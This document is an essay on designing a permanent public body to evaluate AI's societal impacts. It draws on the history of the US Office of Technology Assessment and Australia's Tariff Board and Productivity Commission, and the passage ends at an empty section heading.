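# Designing a standing public body to evaluate the impacts of AI

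## What a standing evaluation body is and what makes it credible

A standing evaluation body is a permanent public organisation that investigates questions and publishes its findings, but has no power to decide policy or punish anyone. It differs from an inquiry that a government sets up for one question and then dissolves. Governments and parliaments have run standing bodies for decades, on subjects from pensions to missile defence, and some politicians now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that members of both parties in the United States are working on a bill to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Because a standing body cannot order anyone to do anything, it has influence only if people believe its findings, including the people those findings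 hurt.

### What it is not

An evaluation body differs from a regulator because it cannot tell companies what to do with their technology. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists a regulator's powers as rule-making, monitoring and sanctioning. An evaluation body may also monitor, and it may even hold an access power, a legal right to obtain data, documents or systems. For example, the governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment could subpoena witnesses and papers, but it could not give companies orders about their technology.

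A statistical office measures things such as employment and earnings in the same way at regular intervals. An evaluation body uses those figures to investigate why they changed and whether AI contributed.

National auditors, formally called supreme audit institutions, oversee how governments use public money, according to *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (OECD/IDI, 2026). AI therefore concerns them when a ministry buys it or uses it to run a programme, and much less when a private employer uses it. But this limit is not strict. The US national auditor, the Government Accountability Office, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). An auditor that does this is acting as an evaluation body, even if it isn't called one.

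A temporary inquiry can do the same work as a standing body and can recruit people for the exact question it is examining, but it cannot return three years later to check whether its forecast held. By then the staff have left and any data-sharing agreements have usually lapsed, which is a serious loss with a technology that changes as fast as AI. Some companies test AI models for a fee, but their client is often the model's developer, who can set the scope of the test and decide how much of the result to publish. These tests also usually examine the model, not the people who use it.

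### Testing a model and evaluating its impact

Evaluating an AI model's impact means finding out what its use has changed for workers, firms, patients or pupils. Testing shows only what the model can do under set conditions, and a model can do very well on a test but change little when it is used.

Medicine has an example of each. Medical licensing exams are a test, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, score almost perfectly on them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary people use such models. They gave 1,298 participants ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or any other source they liked, such as an internet search. According to *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, on the science news site Scimex, the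 chatbot users identified relevant conditions in roughly a third of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44 per cent, no better than the control group.

The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are far behind today's, so those percentages are not a reliable description of current systems. Participants also worked through invented cases. Researchers would have to follow real patients over time to learn whether chatbots have improved a country's health. Even so, the trial gave a health ministry evidence about users, which the exam scores could not provide.

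### Why competent people disagree about AI's impact

Evidence is contested when competent people disagree about it because of data, method, forecasts or values, and evidence on AI's impact is contested for all four reasons.

Companies hold much of the data. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have each published studies of how people use their chatbots, based on their own conversation records. An outside economist who thinks a company classified too many conversations as "work" cannot get the raw records and reclassify them.

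Evaluators often have no clean comparison group. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing work done with and without it. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers are likely to be the ones who gain most from it, so the measured gain is probably too low. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It called the data an unreliable signal, but still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before.

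Many of the questions are about the future. A student who enters medical school this year will not be a fully trained radiologist until the late 2030s. A government deciding how many radiologists to train has to guess what AI will be able to read in a scan by then, and two specialists who agree about every published trial can still guess differently.

People also weigh gains and losses differently. Suppose machine translation saves a million small exporters a little money each and puts several thousand translators out of work. Two economists can accept those numbers and still disagree about whether the change was good.

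A power to obtain data would help the body gather evidence, and better study design would help it make comparisons. Neither would settle disagreements about what will happen in the late 2030s or what society owes to translators. If the body presents these disagreements as technical, it will lose the trust of people disadvantaged by its answers.

### Capture and independence

Findings on questions like these can affect profits and elections, so people will try to influence them. Capture is a sustained shift in a public body's work away from the public interest and towards a particular interest. The term comes from the study of regulators, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a consistent or repeated shift away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. An industry may also benefit from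 a decision by coincidence, by mistake or as a by-product of good policy, so benefit alone does not prove capture. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture has to show the shift, show the industry's intent and action behind it, and offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong. The last requirement is hard to meet because people disagree about what the public interest is. Some define it as what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others as what a calculation of economic welfare recommends.

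Because an evaluation body makes no rules, an interested party would try to influence its choice of questions, its evidence and its timing. That party could as easily be a ministry or a trade union as an AI company. A finding that pleases AI companies is not evidence of capture, because the finding may be correct.

Protection against such pressure can be legal or practical. Legal independence means that the law gives the people in charge fixed terms, limits their dismissal and secures the body's funding. Practical independence means that the body can publish unwelcome findings without suffering for it. Gilardi and Maggetti report at best a weak link between the two. Across 16 European regulators, a one-point rise on the scale of legal independence was associated with a rise of 0.37 on the scale of practical independence from politicians, with a standard error of 0.43. The legal score accounted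 for about 5 per cent of the variation. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than expected from their statutes, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less so.

Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a real connection, and all of them are regulators. Auditors report something similar, however. When OECD/IDI consulted national auditors, 58 per cent of the main factors they named as strengthening their independence were informal, such as trust, professional norms and working relationships. OECD/IDI consider that the lesson also applies to regulators and to the councils that scrutinise budgets, and add that attempts to weaken an auditor often begin with attacks on its reputation. The statute still matters, and it is the part that a designer can write.

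### The test of credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The best-known account of what earns advice a hearing comes from a group at Harvard. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how research did or did not reach people who were managing water on the US Great Plains, forecasting El Niño, breeding crops and running North Atlantic fisheries. They published the argument in a journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Advice, they concluded, needs three qualities at once:

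- Credibility: the audience judges the findings scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- Relevance: the findings bear on a choice that the audience actually faces, and arrive in time for it. Cash and colleagues call this "salience"; later writers such as Sarkki, Niemela and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, use the plainer word.
- Legitimacy: the audience sees the process as unbiased, and as fair to the people and values at stake.

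All three depend on the audience's judgement, so a trade union and an AI company may rate the same study differently. Most readers cannot check a statistical model, so they go by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before.

A serious shortfall in any one of these qualities can undermine the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had scientific standing, but the governments it was meant for largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its authors had chosen. The UN's climate science panel took great care over peer review in its early years, but participants from developing countries still questioned it because so few of their scientists were involved.

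Raising one quality often lowers another. Scientists who exclude politicians protect their credibility but may answer a question that nobody is asking. If they let politicians help frame the question, the work becomes more relevant but starts to look political. Including more participants makes the process fairer but can blur its focus. Cash and colleagues found cases in which the qualities rose together, but they wrote in their 2003 article, as quoted by Goldman, that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others". An AI evaluation body would face this problem in its first study. Engineers from AI companies know the systems best and would quickly spot a naive question, but their presence would give a union a reason to doubt the answer.

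One of the cases, in southwest Nebraska, suggests a solution. Farmers and state officials there wanted to know how measures such as a cap on pumping would affect the groundwater. They set the questions, and federal and university scientists built the model and submitted their work to peer review. A local water manager and a county farm adviser carried messages between the two groups. In the late 1990s, several Texas districts without such go-betweens were ready to limit pumping but had no convincing evidence to show their voters.

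The test has limits as a design tool. It rests mainly on case studies of environmental and farming policy, and Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for the right balance among its three qualities. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, a study based on more than seventy interviews in urban water policy, concluded that these qualities mostly reflect scientists' perspective. Policy-makers, the test's supposed beneficiaries, cared more about whether advice was applicable, comprehensive, well timed and accessible. Much of that list is relevance in more detail, so the study is better read as correcting the test's emphasis than as refuting it. *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) reconsidered the test in an age of digital media and "post-truth" politics and judged it still useful, but called its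 own exploration tentative.

### Three older models

Nobody has decades of experience with a standing body for evaluating AI's impacts, so the closest experience comes from three kinds of organisation that have faced the same demands on other subjects.

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely good and bad effects to inform public decisions. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for this purpose in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. OTA served Congress alone. Committee chairs and OTA's board of senators and representatives could request a study, and its director could start one after consulting the board. OTA published about 750 documents, from full assessments to workshop proceedings. Its reports set out options for legislators without recommending one.

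A productivity commission is a public body that investigates policies that affect how well an economy turns labor and capital into output. Australia's is the best known. The government assigns most of the commission's inquiries. For each one, the commission invites submissions from anyone with a stake, holds public hearings and publishes a draft for criticism before issuing a final report. Unlike OTA, it makes recommendations. Its formal client is the government, but companies, unions and the press also use its work.

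Fiscal councils check or produce budget forecasts and assess government finances independently of ministers. They serve parliaments and voters as much as governments. Of the 38 OECD countries, 29 have at least one. The OECD looked at 35 councils and found that 25 analyse whether public finances are sustainable in the long run and 15 produce economic or budget forecasts. Only six publish dedicated reports on risks to the budget, and four estimate the cost of parties' election promises.

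All of these bodies could persuade but not command, on subjects where a finding could make someone lose money or office. OTA's subject was the closest to AI. The productivity commission has the most practice at hearing interested parties without letting them write the findings. Fiscal councils depend on the organisation they scrutinise. The OECD (2026) notes that finance ministries have more information and resources than the councils do, and lists access to information among the councils' main difficulties. An AI body would find information harder to get, since much of what it needs belongs to private companies, some of them abroad.

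The comparison with fiscal councils is weakest on how easily the work can be checked. Anyone can soon compare a budget forecast with its outturn, the amount the government actually collected or spent. The OECD cites studies that link fiscal councils to smaller errors and less bias in government forecasts. The link does not prove that councils caused the improvement, because governments that already forecast carefully may be the ones that set them up, but researchers could at least measure the difference in accuracy and bias. Cash and colleagues point out that experts can gain credibility this way, as users look back and ask whether they were right.

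Many of AI's effects cannot be checked against a published figure. A statistical office can publish the unemployment rate, but not what the rate would have been without AI. Some forecasts could still be checked. If an evaluation body predicted that call-centre employment would fall by a tenth within three years, anyone could compare that prediction with the actual figures, but people would still argue about how much of the fall was due to AI.

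## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

In the 1960s, many of the experts who advised Congress on large technical programmes worked for the president. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. In the 1972 House debate on OTA, Representative Charles Mosher called Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, wrote that many people saw the office as part of Congress's effort to reassert itself against President Nixon. The Congressional Research Service quotes Bartlett and Mosher and cites Blair.

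### The 1972 law

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* put OTA under a board of thirteen: six senators, six representatives and OTA's director, who had no vote. Each party held three of the six seats from each chamber, however large the majority there. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House every two years. The board needed a majority of its members to issue a subpoena or report a recommendation, so neither party could do either alone with its six votes.

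The board appointed the director for six years but could remove him sooner, and the Act set no grounds for removal. Congress also voted on OTA's funding every year. OTA therefore had very little legal independence. Its main protection was the board's even split between the two parties, because both would have had to agree to dismiss a director.

Outside experts sat on a council with little power. It consisted of ten eminent members of the public, who served four-year terms, and the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004). The council reviewed OTA's work only when the board asked. Earlier bills would have put members of the public on the board itself. According to an early Congressional Research Service paper, a 1967 bill proposed a board of five, all from the public. A 1970 bill gave the public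 seven of thirteen seats, a 1971 version gave it four of eleven, and the final Act gave it none. Emilio Daddario, who had promoted the idea of OTA as a congressman and became its first director, told a House hearing in 1977 that Congress had created the council in a hurry and left its role ill-defined.

Only the board and committee chairs could request a study, so ordinary members of Congress could not. A chair could make a request for himself or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The director could also open a study on his own initiative, but only after consulting the board.

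Government departments had to give OTA the information it asked for. Companies had to do so only if OTA's board voted for a subpoena. Congress also banned OTA from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its staff used other people's tests or paid outsiders for new work. An AI body under the same ban would have to rely on outside laboratories to test models.

### From request to published options

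A study usually began with talks between OTA staff and committee members and aides, before any formal request, according to a flow chart in OTA's CD-ROM archive, *The OTA Legacy*. These talks gave OTA a chance to turn a vague worry into a question it could answer. OTA's *The Assessment Process* describes the later steps. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its most senior minority member. Staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could supply useful information, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead with the study.

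Staff next recruited an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. They wanted a wide range of views and did not seek consensus. The panel met two or three times, suggested other approaches, and read and criticised drafts. Meanwhile, staff held workshops and visited sites, and contractors analysed data and wrote case studies. Panel members could object as strongly as they liked, but OTA alone was responsible for the report's content and conclusions, so it avoided the bargaining over wording that a consensus report usually involves.

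The draft went through internal and outside review. Once the director had approved it, the board decided whether to authorise release. If it did, OTA sent the full report to the committee that had asked for it and a summary to every member of Congress, and published the report. The board's twelve politicians could therefore refuse a proposed study or withhold a finished report. The Act permitted publication but did not require it.

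OTA had about 200 staff when it closed in 1995. Two-thirds were researchers, and 58 per cent of the researchers had doctorates. About 40 per cent of the researchers were temporary staff hired for studies in progress, so OTA could choose some of its staff to suit each study, as a temporary inquiry can. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year also served on panels or attended workshops.

OTA's finished reports compared several courses of action without choosing among them. The Act did not forbid recommendations, but it instructed OTA to identify alternative programmes and compare their impacts, and its majority rule made it hard for the evenly divided board to agree on a formal recommendation. The preferences of OTA's clients in Congress were another reason. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, wrote that many members do not want to be told what to do, but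 want a trustworthy assessment of the pros and cons of their options. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, add that presenting options left the choice between competing values to elected politicians. Critics reply that staff already make value judgments when they choose which options to compare.

Offering options rather than recommendations also kept OTA from taking sides. If it had recommended building or cancelling a weapon, it would have become an ally of the side that already agreed. The drawback was that no member could cite an OTA report as evidence that Congress's own experts had told the House to vote yes.

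### Output, money and staff

By the end of its third full year, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had received 118 requests, 43 of them in that year, when it published ten reports in 23 volumes. OTA issued about 750 publications in total, but many were less substantial documents, so the total is a poor guide to how many big questions it examined.

Congress gave OTA $2 million for its first budget year, 1974, and $21.3 million for 1995. In 2019 dollars, the budget rose from $8.6 million in 1974 to a peak of $35.1 million in 1992, and was $33.4 million in 1995. Congress capped the staff at 130 employees in the 1978 budget year, raised the cap to 139 for 1984 and 143 for 1985, and left it there for ten years. Official counts of more than 200 staff in the 1990s probably include contractors.

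Full assessments were slow. Graves and Schuman give an average of 18 months, and OTA said they took one to two years. According to the Congressional Research Service, no one seems to have kept systematic data on this.

Supporters said OTA more than paid for itself. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican member of its board, told the Senate in 1995 that OTA's study of a Social Security computer purchase had saved $368 million and that its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal scheme to make fuel from coal and other sources, had helped to save $60 billion. Grassley was defending the office from closure at the time, and the larger figure is hard to attribute to OTA because falling oil prices in the 1980s would have weakened the case for synthetic fuel even without its warnings.

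### Automation and work

In the 1980s OTA studied many of the questions that people now ask about AI and jobs. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) covered robots, computer-aided design and other programmable machinery in factories. OTA did not expect these machines to add much to national unemployment in the near term, but it warned that some regions could suffer, especially the industrial states around the Great Lakes. It also studied training and the machines' effects on the quality of factory jobs. *Automation of America's Offices* followed in 1985, and *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986) dealt with how to get displaced adults back into work. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) examined employers' use of computers to monitor staff, for example by counting keystrokes or timing telephone calls, and found few limits on the practice in US law.

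OTA thus divided the question of how machines affect work into narrower ones relevant to different laws. It never tried to produce a single figure for the effect of computers on employment. Even the 1984 forecast is hard to evaluate. Great Lakes factories did cut jobs, but imports and a strong dollar also contributed to the losses in those years.

### The crisis of 1977 and its repair

OTA earned little trust in its first years. Board members had placed their own aides inside the office. By 1977, as Erica Goldman recounts for the Federation of American Scientists, a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of taking over the agency. The board's Republican vice chair had quit, appropriators had cut the budget, and Daddario had resigned. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* quotes his resignation letter, in which he wrote that he had always planned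 to leave once the first phase of OTA's development was over. The political conflict may also have contributed to his decision.

Russell Peterson, the next director, drew up a list of priority topics, hoping that OTA could inform policy on its own initiative. Congress disliked this, and Peterson did not stay long. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that handled OTA's funding, told a hearing that colleagues were calling its studies mediocre and saying that most of them gathered dust in a warehouse.

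The repair came mainly from changes in practice, which made OTA more independent. According to Goldman, the board stopped taking part in hiring and no longer picked the advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, worked to keep OTA out of partisan fights and refused to endorse legislative proposals. OTA's legal independence did not change. The U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* chapter still provides for the board that Congress designed in 1972, with the same membership rules and powers. Politicians could therefore withdraw the added independence without changing the law.

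Outsiders noticed the change. In January 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player". In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more centre-left Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

### The missile defence paper

In 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against ballistic missiles. The next year, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a background paper for OTA on whether lasers and similar weapons could provide one. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be the basis of national policy.

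The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, questioned its technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They commended Carter's work and advised Gibbons not to withdraw the paper, and OTA let it stand.

In November the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, by Michael Warner. Warner charged that at least one OTA division had put the political goal of discrediting the missile programme ahead of balanced analysis, and that OTA's paper had disclosed highly sensitive information. Warner also described Gibbons's three reviewers as unsympathetic to strategic defence, but praised OTA's independence and called its quality controls as careful as those of the other congressional agencies. Warner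 proposed that Congress thoroughly review OTA, and was most worried about products that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

In April 1988, Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that OTA had been obsessed with proving the initiative wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, replied in 2016 that OTA had recognized that the technology would not work as its promoters claimed, and said so.

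Later events have tended to support Carter's conclusion, since the United States has never deployed a shield of directed-energy weapons in space. That does not show what motives the staff had in 1984, because a biased process can still reach a correct conclusion. The complaint about the reviewers also has some merit. When an agency's director picks the people who judge a disputed paper, opponents have a reason to dismiss the verdict, however good the reviewers are.

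Gibbons seems to have accepted part of the criticism. In *TAB Review of OTA Documents*, a memo to the board dated 25 May, Gibbons (1984) explained that OTA had spent five years developing background papers and technical memoranda because committees often worked to tight timetables. He usually sent these papers to the board for information, only two or three days before release. He wrote that "recent experience" had shown that a sufficiently controversial paper needed review by an advisory panel and the board before release. The memo does not name the missile paper, but that paper is the obvious candidate. From then on he would submit sensitive short papers to the board for approval, and the rest would carry a warning on the front cover that the board had not reviewed them.

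OTA had introduced short papers to answer the complaint that it was slow, but it released one without the usual checks, and that paper gave its opponents their best evidence of bias. An AI body will face the same pressure to publish quickly, because the systems it studies may be out of date within months. Gibbons's rule was a sensible compromise that allowed quick papers on ordinary subjects and required full review for those likely to be controversial. The rule does depend on someone correctly predicting which papers will be controversial.

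### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of the House in November 1994 for the first time in forty years, on a platform that included cutting committee staff by a third. The following June, the House Appropriations Committee proposed to end OTA's funding. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, tried to save most of it by moving its analysts to the Congressional Research Service on a budget of $15 million, but his proposal was not included in the final law. OTA closed on 29 September 1995. President Clinton vetoed the first version of the spending bill four days later, for reasons unrelated to OTA, and signed an identical one in November. Congress provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and the new law put OTA's records and computers under the control of the Architect of the Capitol, the official who looks after Congress's buildings.

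Congress closed OTA by declining to fund it, without needing to repeal the 1972 Act. Half of its board seats were already empty because the House had not appointed members for the new Congress, leaving only the senators.

Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, gave duplication as the reason for closing the office, arguing that the Congressional Research Service's science division and GAO's scientific staff could do the same work. The complaint about duplication dated from the 1970s, but later events weaken it. According to Graves and Schuman, GAO lost 19.6 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 1996 and the Congressional Research Service lost 12.7 per cent, so both had fewer people for the extra work. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. The Senate Appropriations Committee had already warned that merging the two research agencies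 would substantially harm the Congressional Research Service because their purposes and methods were so different.

The complaint that OTA was slow was fair. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that too many of its reports had arrived well after Congress had made its decision. But OTA had worked at much the same pace through the 1980s while its budget grew, so slowness cannot explain why Congress closed it in 1995.

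Perceived partisanship explains some of the hostility, and resentment over the missile paper lasted for years. But the debate did not follow party lines. Grassley and Ted Stevens, both Republicans, defended OTA in the Senate, while Harry Reid, a Democrat, called it "a luxury". The rules on requests were a less obvious source of partisanship. The board was split evenly between the parties, but committee chairs made most of the requests, and every House committee chair from 1972 to 1994 was a Democrat. A House Republican could therefore accept a report's findings and still feel that Democrats had chosen the question. Peha considers it unsurprising that the minority party complained of bias in those circumstances.

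The best evidence that Congress closed OTA as a symbol of budget cutting comes from David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, who supported closing it. He told a House hearing in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but that cutting something of its own would give Congress the moral authority to make large cuts elsewhere in government. The saving was trivial, since OTA took less than one per cent of the legislative branch's budget. Graves and Schuman consider symbolism by far the most important motive, ahead of the missile dispute and the suspicion of bias.

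Symbolism explains the timing of OTA's closure, but Congress could have made an example of another agency. Goldman argues that OTA was vulnerable because too few members ever used it. Graves and Schuman report that OTA received many more requests than it could accept. However, those requests came from only a few committees. Between 1990 and 1995, the House Small Business Committee requested one report, while the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee requested 55. Most members had never been able to ask OTA for anything, and the committees that did rely on it were fighting cuts of their own in 1995.

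The best-known account of OTA's position is *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, in which the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the structure of an institution shapes the strategy of its experts. An adviser to a president serves one person and has reason to favour that person's views. OTA served members of both parties, any of whom could turn against it, so it was safest when it favoured none. Bimber also observed that OTA contributed to lawmaking less formally than the other congressional support agencies did. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of bills that committees approve, and Congress uses those estimates in its budget rules. No rule required Congress to consult OTA. *The Political Economy of Expertise*, a 2019 essay in Cato Unbound, argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but no constituency to defend it. The historian Gregory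 Kunkle had made a similar point in 1995, warning that an office that avoided controversy to prove itself unbiased risked becoming invisible.

The essay also suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. That seems doubtful, because an office that leaned towards the Democrats, who had controlled the House throughout the OTA's existence, would have been an even easier target for the new majority. The other half of Bimber's explanation, that the OTA had no fixed place in legislative procedure, is more useful to a designer, because a legislature can give a body such a place by law without asking it to take sides.

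The evidence suggests that Congress closed an agency when it did because the new majority wanted a symbolic cut, and that OTA was the easiest choice because it had a small clientele and an informal role. The charges of duplication, slowness and bias gave members respectable reasons to vote for the closure.

### What Congress did without it

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You tested whether the committees that had relied on OTA turned to outside experts after it closed. They assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, and sorted the witnesses by employer. They then compared the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees, which had used OTA heavily, with the other House committees before and after 1995. This difference-in-differences method removes any change that affected all the committees equally.

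Before 1995 the two groups of committees had followed similar trends. Afterwards the heavy users invited relatively fewer witnesses from universities and think tanks. These witnesses had averaged 7.3 per cent of the total before the cut, and their share fell by at least 24 per cent of that, or a little under two percentage points. The drop persisted through 2000, when the study period ended. The total number of witnesses at these committees' hearings also fell, but soon recovered.

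Ban and colleagues had reason to expect this result, because OTA staff had known which scientists to call and how to sort through competing opinions. Without those staff, a committee would find it harder to arrange expert testimony even if it wanted more. The result is also evidence against Packard's assumption that other sources would fill the gap, at least at hearings.

The evidence is still thin. Only two committees received the "treatment", so anything else that happened to them in 1995 could have produced the same pattern. They got new Republican chairs, who may simply have preferred other kinds of witness. House committees also lost about a third of their staff between 1994 and 1996, and staff find and prepare witnesses. The comparison accounts for cuts that affected every committee equally, but not for the possibility that they hurt technical committees more. Ban and colleagues suggest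 that the staff cuts help explain why the committees could not make up for the loss of OTA. The study also counts who testified, but does not measure what Congress learned or whether its laws got worse.

Members of Congress disagreed about whether they lacked sound analysis after OTA closed. Holt told a 2006 hearing that Congress had not got what it needed in the decade since the closure, according to the American Institute of Physics. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chair of the House science committee and a past supporter of OTA, thought that in many cases Congress had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act on it. If Boehlert was right, a new evaluation body would improve the evidence on AI without necessarily changing many votes.

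Congress eventually looked for a substitute. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. Three senators asked for one on border control, and GAO chose to study biometric technologies, which identify people by features such as fingerprints. GAO consulted 35 outside experts, convened through the National Academies, a non-profit body that advises the government on science. It published the assessment in November 2002, and a study of cybersecurity for critical infrastructure followed in 2004.

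GAO's technology assessment work remained small for years. Bills in 2004 to give GAO a legal mandate for technology assessment did not pass, and the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a centre for it. Senate appropriators told GAO to take on only assessments supported by the leaders of both chambers, a stricter condition than OTA had ever faced. The appropriations reports for budget years 2011 to 2014 contained no direction to GAO on technology assessment. GAO completed 16 assessments by the end of 2019, fewer than one a year.

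In 2019, at Congress's request, GAO created a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people, with plans to reach 70 by the end of that budget year and eventually as many as 140, close to OTA's old staff cap. Unlike OTA, the assessment programme sits within a large agency that Congress is unlikely to abolish as a gesture. But as of April 2020 Congress had still not written technology assessment into GAO's statute. The programme rested on instructions in the reports that accompany annual spending bills. Congress can drop such instructions in any year without repealing anything, much as it ended OTA's funding without repealing OTA's statute.

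## Productivity commissions and their record

Australia has had a standing body to evaluate its economy for about a century. The Tariff Board, which dates from 1922, became the Industries Assistance Commission in 1974, the Industry Commission in 1990 and the Productivity Commission in 1998. The body has survived several governments that disliked its advice. But for its first forty years it mostly approved what manufacturers asked for, even though it had its own statute and heard evidence in public.

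### The Tariff Board

The Board advised on tariffs, the import taxes that protected Australian manufacturers from foreign competition. A tariff makes some people richer and others poorer, so Parliament gave the Board what a Productivity Commission speech calls a quasi-judicial role. By law, the government had to send an industry's request to the Board before imposing or raising a tariff.

The Board's terms of reference made its independence nearly useless. As Holthouse (2014) explains in *Australia's Productivity Commission*, a study for an Australian foreign ministry programme, the Board considered whether cheaper imports threatened a particular Australian product and whether a tariff would protect it. It usually answered yes to both questions, and it did not consider the cost to customers or to other firms that needed the product.

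It is hard to say whether this was capture. Most politicians and voters in the 1920s wanted protection, so by one definition the Board was serving the public interest. The evidence of deliberate interference is better for the early 1960s, and it points to the trade ministry. John McEwen, the trade minister, worded his requests so that the Board could hardly refuse them. Alf Rattigan, who became the Board's chairman in 1963, complained that the ministry had also influenced appointments in ways that put off capable candidates. Rattigan was McEwen's opponent by then, but *Australian Trade Liberalisation Policy* (Jones, 2016), which is otherwise unsympathetic to Rattigan's cause, reports that Rattigan's predecessor, the economist Leslie Melville, had resigned over similar pressure.

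The Board had also neglected its power to open inquiries on its own initiative, leaving many high tariffs from the 1930s unexamined.

### A chairman, a measure and a law

McEwen chose Rattigan, a career customs official, and expected him to be compliant. McEwen also gave Rattigan control over the Board's staff, which he had refused Melville. Pincus (2024) writes in the biography *Godfrey Alfred (Alf) Rattigan (1911–2000)* that McEwen came to regret the appointment.

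Rattigan became a reformer gradually. In 1965 he signed a report recommending high protection for industrial chemicals. His views changed through talks with a sceptical Board member and a Board official, Bill Carmichael, and through the work of academic economists, especially Max Corden.

Corden had developed a measure called the effective rate of protection. Suppose a car sells for $20,000 on the world market and contains $12,000 of imported parts, so the assembler's own work is worth $8,000. An official tariff rate of 25 per cent on cars, with none on parts, lets the assembler charge $25,000. The value of its own work rises to $13,000, an effective rate of 62.5 per cent. The Board's researchers found that protection was much higher, and cost the economy more, than the official rates suggested.

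In its annual report for 1966–67, the Board proposed sorting industries by effective rate into three bands (above 50 per cent, between 25 and 50, and below 25) and reviewing the highest band first. Jones calls the cut-offs arbitrary. Academics and people in industry also questioned the measure itself, which in its simple form assumes that a firm would use the same parts in the same proportions without the tariff. Still, the Board could now compare a carmaker with a shirtmaker on the same scale, whereas before it had set a separate tariff for each product.

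McEwen tried to stop the programme. In 1967 Rattigan gave a major speech over ministerial objection, relying on his position as an independent statutory officer. In December 1970 McEwen asked the cabinet to impose restrictive guidelines on the Board, but someone leaked his submission to a newspaper and the attempt failed. The reviews began in 1971. The Board had no more legal independence than before, but its chairman was now prepared to use it and its staff could back him up.

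The Board could propose reviews, but only a government could cut tariffs. Gough Whitlam, the Labor leader who became prime minister in December 1972, wanted a more productive economy to help pay for his social programme. In July 1973 his government cut all tariffs by a quarter. It acted on the advice of a secret committee chaired by Rattigan, although he had championed public inquiry. The committee did not examine which industries were vulnerable.

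The Australian Parliament then replaced the Board with a new commission, which took over in January 1974 under the *Industries Assistance Commission Act 1973*. Its remit covered every form of government assistance to every industry, and its guidelines required it to consider the effects on consumers, other industries and the economy as a whole. This broader test mattered more than any change in independence, because a carmaker could no longer justify a tariff just by proving that the tariff would help it.

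In its first major report, the commission recommended lower protection for cars and argued that the total job losses would be smaller than one year's ordinary turnover in the labour market. Manufacturers, unions and some state governments attacked the report, and the government raised protection instead. Rattigan responded by publishing later reports in draft, so that interested parties would have to make their claims while others could still check them.

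Anderson (2020), a trade economist, writes that after the 1973 cut the government reimposed import quotas for the most protected manufacturers, and that lasting reform began only in the mid-1980s.

### How the commission works now

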